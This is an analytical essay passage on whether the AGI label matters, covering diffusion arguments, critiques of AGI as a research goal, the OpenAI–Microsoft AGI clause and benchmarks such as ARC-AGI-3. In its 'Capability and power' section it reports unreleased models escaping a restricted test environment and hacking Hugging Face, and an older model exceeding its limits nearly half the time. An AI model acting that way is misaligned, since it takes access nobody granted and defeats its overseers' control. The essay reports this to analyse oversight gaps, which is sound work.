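If AI systems can do a month of software work by 2028, people will probably still disagree about whether those systems are AGI. Supporters of the irrelevance position expect that disagreement to matter little. Some deny that reaching any particular level of ability has sudden effects. Others consider AGI a poor goal for research, doubt that even humans have general intelligence, or regard the term as marketing.

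### Why a declaration would change little

When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some commentators called it AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, replied that if AGI were as momentous as people say, it should be obvious when somebody has built it. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal and which affected the war and world politics almost at once. They don't expect AGI to be unmistakable when it is built or to have such immediate effects.

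Their main reason is diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. Before a hospital benefits from a better model, somebody has to build a suitable product, staff have to learn to use it, managers have to reorganise the work, and regulators may have to approve it. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted. Kapoor and Narayanan set out this view at length in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to have large effects over several decades.

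Suppose a new ability takes one year to develop, three years to turn into reliable products, ten years to work into the way firms operate and six years to fit into the law. If these stages follow one another, they take 20 years in total. Making AI research 12 times as fast would cut the first stage to a month, but the whole process would still take about 19 years.

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to competition between countries. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If the benefits take decades to arrive, such a lead is worth little, and the country that puts AI to use most effectively will gain more than the one that builds AGI first. They therefore oppose a "Manhattan Project for AGI" and see little value in restricting chip exports to gain a few months.

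People who think the question matters little doubt that a better definition of AGI would help. Some definitions depend on a system's effects, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. But whether a model can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, and laboratory tests of the model can't determine that. Other definitions depend on a system's inner workings, which are hard to observe. Test scores are available immediately, but developers can train a model to score well without making it more useful. Businesses therefore can't decide what to buy, and governments can't decide what to regulate, based on a declaration of AGI.

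One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples is now dated. They wrote that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, a task people find trivial. Demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 included booking a tennis court, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. On the day of the launch, however, Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, complained that his computer still could not automatically get his mother home from the airport. Much of the delay that Kapoor and Narayanan describe comes between a demonstration and a product that people can rely on.

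### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Critics of the normal-technology view answer that AI, unlike electricity, could help with its own adoption. An AI agent might write the software that connects it to a hospital's records and train the staff. It can also use the computers offices already have, whereas factories had to install new wiring and motors to use electricity.

In the example above, suppose AI cut product development from three years to one and reorganisation from ten years to four, but the law still took six. The total would fall from 20 years to 12. The change would be great but not sudden, because courts, elections and clinical trials would limit its speed.

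Some uses can skip some of these stages, though. A programmer can use a new model on the day it comes out, and an AI company can use its own model even earlier. AI research could therefore speed up quickly even if hospitals changed slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan expect bottlenecks such as the cost of computation to limit this speedup, but they concede that they could be wrong. They write that if recursive self-improvement turned out to be possible, it might have some sudden effects, so governments and companies need early warning of it.

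This concession is important because it allows for one development that could change a great deal quickly. But they point out that this development is different from AGI, and that either could come without the other. OpenAI's figures on its research agents and METR's study of Anthropic are early attempts at such a warning, and neither required a definition of AGI.

### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that fears about AGI confuse capability, which is solving given tasks correctly, with power, which is the ability to change the environment. They say that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes both when he describes "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and to order materials and direct experiments, which are powers that people can grant or withhold. They expect companies to keep AI under supervision because mistakes are bad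 for business, and they want regulation to strengthen this incentive where necessary.

The events of summer 2026 make the distinction less reassuring. Hindustan Times reports that unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Nobody had granted them this access. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that the environment was badly designed and that engineers can fix it. OpenAI reports that in a similar test Astra never exceeded its limits, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its limits nearly half the time.

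But a system that is good at finding security flaws can widen its own access, so its power depends partly on its capability. People decide how much access it starts with, but they may not be able to enforce that limit. This weakens the argument that humans can simply choose to keep AI a tool. It gives much less support to the idea that AGI is an important milestone, because a system could be dangerously good at hacking without being good at most other things.

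### Six traps for research

A different argument concerns what researchers should aim for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- Illusion of Consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal. Disagreement is not itself the problem. Researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, but they do so openly, which lets the concepts adapt.
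- Supercharging Bad Science: vague goals encourage claims that no experiment could refute. For example, one team took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
- Presuming Value-Neutrality: researchers present a goal as purely technical when it includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues put Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence in this category.
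- Goal Lottery: luck or money selects a goal that has too little merit of its own. Developers compete for the top score on a benchmark because it brings funding and prestige, even if it says little about how well the system works in practice.
- Generality Debt: developers promise that a system will be general, and so put off deciding what it is for. The name alludes to technical debt, the future work that programmers create when they take shortcuts.
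- Normalized Exclusion: the people a system will affect, and experts in other fields, have little say in what researchers build.

Generality Debt has a practical consequence for safety. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. A lift maker, for example, can run a lift all day with the maximum number of passengers. If a company advertises a system as able to do anything, nobody knows which conditions to test.

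Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more people in setting them. For instance, a team might aim to halve the number of tumours that a system misses on X-rays, and radiologists could then judge whether the team had succeeded. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that the field only needs a better definition of AGI. They grant that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps, but answer that people want AGI as a goal because it promises one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the words "intelligence" and "generality" raise hopes that no careful definition can remove.

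Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. But this goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people who agree on it may want very different things, which is the first of the six traps.

The evidence that AGI makes the traps worse is also weaker than the evidence that the traps exist. One of the paper's examples of exclusion, image recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas, had a narrow purpose. Broad ambitions can also lead to specific work. DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI, and the company later developed AlphaFold by giving a team one well-defined scientific problem. An ambition like theirs may attract money and talented people while specific goals guide the daily work.

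The arrival of AGI could matter even if AGI is a bad goal. People who live by a river want to know whether a flood is coming, even though nobody is trying to cause one. The six traps are a good reason to set more specific research goals, but they do not show that AGI would have little effect.

### Is human intelligence general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a position paper LeCun co-wrote, starts from his view that human intelligence is itself specialised. It argues that evolution shaped people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, who loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. On this view, he is good at chess only by comparison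 with other humans.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

A simple calculation supports this reply. Consider rules that take $n$ yes-or-no facts and return a yes or a no. There are $2^n$ possible combinations of facts, and a rule can assign either answer to each of them, so the number of possible rules is

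$$2^{2^n}.$$

With 10 facts, there are about $10^{308}$ rules. Storing an arbitrary rule for $n$ facts takes $2^n$ bits, because the rule may have no pattern that would allow a shorter description. That is about 140 terabytes for 50 facts, and for 100 facts, no computer on Earth could hold the rule.

But nearly all these rules are random lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. No finite machine could learn them all, so if generality required this, nothing could be general. When people call a system general, they usually mean that it is more general than others. A chatbot is more general than MYCIN, a program that could only diagnose infections, although both cover a negligible share of all conceivable tasks.

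Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose somebody has to guess the next binary digit after 0, 1, 0, 1. Half of all possible sequences that start this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so every method is right half the time on average. But some sequences are more common than others in the real world, and a method that looks for patterns does much better than chance there. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem about Dr. Ingenia has the same limitation.

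In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, but they object to calling it general and to using humans as the benchmark. They think self-supervised learning (in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it) and world models are promising routes to SAI, but they do not require any particular design. LeCun's own research follows these routes.

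Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good definition must describe something feasible, be consistent, and give researchers a way to measure progress. SAI has trouble meeting the last requirement, because the result depends on how learning times are averaged and which tasks are included. Suppose system A learns chess in 1 hour and a new language in 100, while system B needs 10 hours for each. The ordinary average is 50.5 hours for A and 10 for B, which makes B about five times as fast. The geometric mean (the square root of the two times multiplied together) is 10 hours for both. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise the Charter's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but testing SAI also requires choosing tasks. They leave open what makes a task useful, and say their argument does not depend on it.

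SAI is also more demanding than most definitions of AGI, because it covers every human task, including physical ones, and requires the system to surpass people. Many readers would call it an ambitious version of AGI. The proposal therefore replaces one distant target with another, and people could argue just as long about whether a system had reached it.

A more useful argument for the irrelevance position is that AI can be valuable without being general. AlphaFold transformed the prediction of protein shapes, though it can do nothing else. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a specialized system will usually outperform a general one with the same resources, because unrelated tasks compete for the network's capacity.

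But the two approaches can work together. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine an improved version of o3 that plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. The engine is the specialist, but the model has to identify when a specialist is needed and find it. For a new problem that needs several specialists, choosing and combining them could be the hardest part, and a system would need broad ability to do it well. Systems can be useful without being general, which is a good reason to look beyond AGI, but generality still has value.

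### AGI as a marketing term

Some of the sharpest dismissals of the term "AGI" have come from people who sell AI. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that by August he was saying the term was not useful. Later that year, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they said they would "define what that means" when the time came. A few days before Astra's launch, Altman called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to a second-hand report in Hindustan Times.

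At the launch, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When one asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, who quotes the exchange from The New Stack, took this as an admission that the term had become marketing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. GDPval was an obvious test to cite, since OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of such work, though the omission does not show that Astra did badly.

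The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, examines how people benefit from promising AGI. If AGI always seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for data centres. Governments have a reason to help American companies build it first, and an excuse not to deal with the effects of existing systems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has played down data centres' harm to the climate, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it.

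The institute objects that this argument leaves out how AGI would supply the political will and international cooperation that climate policy needs. This objection is strong because it would still apply if AGI were certain to arrive next year. The institute also objects that AGI turns technologists into supposed experts on everything and sidelines people such as nurses, who know how a hospital works.

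The institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a warning. The Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars seeking broad advances in AI, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate the field, and the programme failed to reach its goals. More controversially, the institute says that warnings about an AI catastrophe also help the industry, because they portray flawed systems as all-powerful. Such warnings can still be correct even if they help the industry.

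The term AGI can help sell products and still mean something. The AI Now Institute's analysis is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the label matters little. If the promise of AGI attracts billions of dollars and delays regulation, what people call AGI matters a great deal, even if the term does not identify any important property of the systems.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

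The AGI label also had contractual force for several years. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, tracks the wording from then on. According to VentureBeat, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system.

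The leaked profit threshold of about $100 billion comes from a 2023 agreement. According to the report Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems needed only the ability to generate that sum. This left plenty of room for dispute, since potential earnings are much harder to establish than actual ones.

On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) published new terms, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft (2025) published them too. A joint statement in February, which OpenAI (2026) posted on its website, said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. Neither announcement gave the definition. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced an amended agreement that changed the most important terms:

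| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models developed after AGI | through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |
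| Role of AGI | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | not mentioned |

The April announcement says the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. Brockman supported that reading in September, when he said the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

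The clause is a counterexample to Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. When they wrote this in 2025, Microsoft could have lost valuable rights through such a declaration. Under the October terms, a formal declaration that the panel verified would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods. OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which explains why they wanted outside experts to decide.

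But the label had this force only because two companies wrote it into a contract, and it lost that force when they took it out. When Brockman spoke of the AGI era four months after the April agreement, his words had no known effect on the companies' obligations to each other. The history of the clause therefore supports a narrower version of the irrelevance position, which is that people can make a great deal depend on the word AGI but can usually find something better to use, such as a date or a sum of money.

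### Thresholds for particular dangers

Chen and colleagues, who claimed in *Nature* that AGI has arrived, think recognising this is important for policy and risk. The breadth of current models gives their view some support. A regulator can test a medical scanner for its one purpose, but a system that can attempt almost any cognitive task has uses that nobody has listed. Governments that think of language models as better autocomplete may prepare for too few of these uses. But governments cannot work out which dangers to prepare for just from knowing that a system is AGI, because it could meet Chen and colleagues' standard and still be poor at designing weapons or breaking into computers.

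Safety frameworks deal with such abilities one at a time. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for particular dangers, and Astra was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Hindustan Times reports that Astra can discover unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks on well-defended systems. Because of this rating, OpenAI reserved its strongest cyber tools for an approved group of security experts. Astra was also labelled "AGI" at about the same time, but that label had no comparable consequence.

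Laws can also set thresholds without mentioning AGI. As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. This threshold only roughly indicates what a model can do, but officials can apply it without agreeing on what intelligence is.

Existing rules leave gaps. OpenAI wrote its own framework and decides when a model has crossed a threshold. Constantin points out that the American government's review of new models is voluntary and is not advance approval, and that the European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once it is on the market. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so the Commission could not have used those powers before the attack. Giving outside evaluators earlier access might close this gap, whereas defining AGI would not.

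Specific thresholds also cover only the dangers foreseen by the people who set them. A broadly capable model, unlike a chess engine, might have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test, such as helping someone make a poison. Regulators therefore have good reason to measure how broad a system's abilities are and how quickly it acquires new ones, but they can do this without deciding how much breadth makes a system AGI.

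## How current systems do on tests proposed for general intelligence

It is harder to measure how broad a system's abilities are than to test it for one dangerous skill. Any test contains a limited number of tasks, while generality is about how a system handles tasks that nobody picked in advance. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its average performance over all the tasks it might meet:

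$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)].$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the score of model $M$ on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ is the distribution that determines how often each task comes up. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on writing tasks and 0.1 on spatial puzzles. If 80% of its tasks involve writing and the rest are spatial puzzles, its average is 0.74, but if the split is even, it is 0.5. Nobody knows $Q$ for human life as a whole, so anyone designing a test of general intelligence has to choose the tasks and their weights.

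Tests are also better at finding gaps than at proving generality. A system that fails a task most adults find easy lacks an ability those adults have, unless the test's format caused the failure. But passing one task doesn't show that a system can do others, so it may still fail at those.

### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3 to find such a gap. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 original games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from the internet would help as little as possible. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine mechanisms from earlier ones.

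The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, it scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, a system that matches the baseline on the first three and fails the last two scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

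To set the baselines, the foundation brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and had ten of them attempt each game for the first time. For each level, it ranked those who finished by their number of actions and used the middle person's count, or the third person's if four finished. A game qualified if at least two of the ten people completed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

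The other 110 games are secret, and the foundation uses 55 of them to test commercial models. When it launched the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. A little later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

The format may explain part of the early failures. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The two results are not directly comparable, because the text versions lost some of the spatial logic and the public games are easier than the secret ones. Still, the near-zero score did not mean that the model was unable to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game.

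### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it shortens a long history by compaction, which replaces older material with a condensed version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the secret games for each setting of how much the model reasons:

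| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and the most reasoning. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even after the systems learned to finish the games.

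The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

### Whether the memory belongs to the system

OpenAI had already argued in July that the Standard harness held its models back. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 past grids. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

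The argument for counting this memory as part of the system is that the human testers also remembered their plans from one move to the next. A test that erased those plans would mostly measure note-taking skill. The same two features contain no advice about the games. ChatGPT normally uses them, and other developers can switch them on.

ARC Prize answered that standard settings keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. If every company supplied its own memory, a higher score might come from better software rather than a better model. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came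 from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

Some of the intelligence behind a score can also come from the people who built the harness. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* later claimed a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports that well-designed harnesses now saturate the public games. Such results are weak evidence about a model, since anyone can study the public games before building a harness.

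We can reasonably count an addition as part of the system if it would help just as much with unrelated work. Keeping earlier reasoning helps with a tax return as well as with a game, but a routine that locates the player's piece on a coloured grid would not help with a tax return. The memory in the Provider Adapter is therefore part of the system. The games on which Astra scored 99.9% were also secret. So I would use 99.9% to judge what the deployed system can do and 62.7% to compare it with other companies' models. Neither figure is evidence of continual learning, because carrying reasoning through one game is different from getting better at a job over several months.

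### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

Astra met ARC Prize's standard for beating the test, but ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small part of that ability because they have fixed rules, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. Starting a business or looking after a sick relative has none of these features. Toby Walsh, quoted by Information Age, says that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency rather than all of human intelligence.

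Results from other tests support this caution. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of broad ability, the same as its predecessor. On ARC-AGI-3, though, its like-for-like score was eight times its predecessor's. The index may have missed a real improvement, and Artificial Analysis, the testing company that compiles it, replaced it with a harder version the next day. But if both tests measured one underlying general ability, such different results would be surprising.

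Dhar and colleagues similarly observed that the earlier ARC tests ranked models differently from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. That comparison is less convincing, because voters may prefer an answer for its style. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a finding that some companies privately tried many versions of a model on the site and published only the best one's result.

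### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* proposes a much broader test than a set of games. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. They divide the mental abilities of a well-educated adult into ten categories worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI.

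| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a problem in geometry | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | add a number to a list and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
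| Long-term memory storage | recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | say which flat pattern folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy out a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

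GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination almost never found in people. Unevenness like this makes tests designed for people harder to interpret when a machine takes them.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a strength to hide a weakness. Their main example is using a very long context window in place of lasting memory, which they say is expensive and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. Compaction in the Provider Adapter looks like another contortion, since it condenses what the model has seen without changing the model. However, a system that saves notes could answer many of the memory questions, such as the one about the address. The dispute over whether it would deserve the points is the same as the one over Astra's harness.

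In August 2026, the summary on the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Neither total therefore describes a current system, and the zero for memory storage is more than a year old. The paper places the ARC tests under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was only 3 points short of full marks, so the large rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores could add at most 3 points out of 100. With those 3 points, Astra would total 60 if it otherwise matched GPT-5.

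### How the weights shape the total

The same results give very different totals under other weightings:

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities equal | 27% | 57% |
| Long-term memory storage counts three times | 23% | 48% |
| Only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning | 45% | 90% |
| Only the three memory abilities | 20% | 27% |
| Six more abilities, with a score of zero on each | 17% | 36% |

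The last row reflects an early choice by Hendrycks and colleagues. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory abilities from the 16 broad abilities in the psychological framework they adapted. They wanted to measure mental abilities rather than sensing and movement, which suits definitions of AGI that exclude physical skills. Somebody who thinks intelligence needs a body would object and arrive at a much lower total.

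Equal weights also let one strength make up for an unrelated weakness. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage. Its speed would still add 9 points to its overall score, though it could retain nothing from one session to the next.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this with the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so one very low score pulls down the whole result. On the four parts of working memory, GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50%. The ordinary average is 43.8%, but the paper gives a geometric mean of 1.9%. A zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the calculation must have replaced it with a tiny positive number, about 0.0001 on a scale of 100. Replacing it with 1 would have given 18.8%, so the method swaps one arbitrary choice for another, the number used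 in place of zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total score can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores. This is sensible, because an employer can't tell from a total of 57% whether a system would remember last month's decisions.

### Tests that Astra has not taken

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over several decades. The society published it on 10 September, a few days after Huang's declaration. The society says no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The table shows some of the tests the paper discusses, with Marcus's verdict in the last row.

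| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence about Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | learn unfamiliar games | 62.7% and 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operate ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | answer expert questions in many fields | 57.2% |
| Imitation Game (the Turing test) | converse like a person | results from earlier GPT models only |
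| Lovelace Test | create something its designers cannot account for | results from earlier GPT models only |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | complete at least eight of ten tasks | no AI had completed any, as far as Marcus knew at the launch |

Astra has mostly taken tests that a computer can administer and score. Other proposed tests are much harder to carry out. The coffee test, attributed to Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, and Astra would need a robot to attempt it. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs people are paid for. The AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It also warns against crediting Astra with results from other systems, such as a proposed mathematical proof by a stronger internal model at OpenAI.

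The Marcus-Brundage tasks come from a bet made at the end of 2024 between Marcus and Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. A panel of judges will decide whether AI systems can perform eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If they can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

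When Astra came out, Marcus hoped to see whether it could make progress on any of the ten tasks, according to a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. A few days later, he apparently credited it with one or two. Astra's success in unfamiliar games is relevant to the video game task, but those games are played on a grid of coloured cells and are much simpler than most commercial games. The judges have not ruled on this result.

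The consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Marcus co-wrote the definition based on a well-educated adult, and hardly any such adult could make a Nobel-worthy discovery. The objection is fair if one treats the ten tasks as a minimum for AGI, but they are still useful, since a system that passed eight would be hard to dismiss as narrow. However, the bet refers to "AI systems", so several specialised systems might win it together without any one of them being general.

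### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Scores can also be inaccurate measures of the skill being tested. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard programming test, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company created it in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older collection, with three experts reviewing each one. In an audit announced in February 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found that 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions.

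The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems the auditors checked, which were ones a strong model had struggled with and so were more likely to be faulty. They found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If the tests for those 82 rejected every solution except the original programmer's, a perfect engineer who had never seen the answers would score at most 83.6%. The best models were already scoring around 80%, so the differences between their scores may have had little to do with skill.

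The audit also found contamination, which means that test material had got into the training data. Models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. If a share $c$ of the answers has leaked and a model solves a share $a$ of the other problems, its score is

$$c + (1-c)\,a.$$

A model that can solve 60% of a test's problems scores 68% if 20% of the answers have leaked into its training data. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so nobody can correct a score without knowing the size of both effects. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is reliable in all circumstances.

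They also point to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. They acknowledge that part of this drop occurred because the new problems are longer and harder, but they think such evidence undermines the whole argument that benchmark scores show general ability.

That conclusion is too broad, because leaked answers cannot help with unpublished problems, and Astra's games were secret. Contamination also cannot explain the gap between Astra's two scores, since the same model played the same games with both harnesses.

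Even when a test is kept secret, a model can train on imitations of it. Developers can ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a Google model that used those tests' numerical code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

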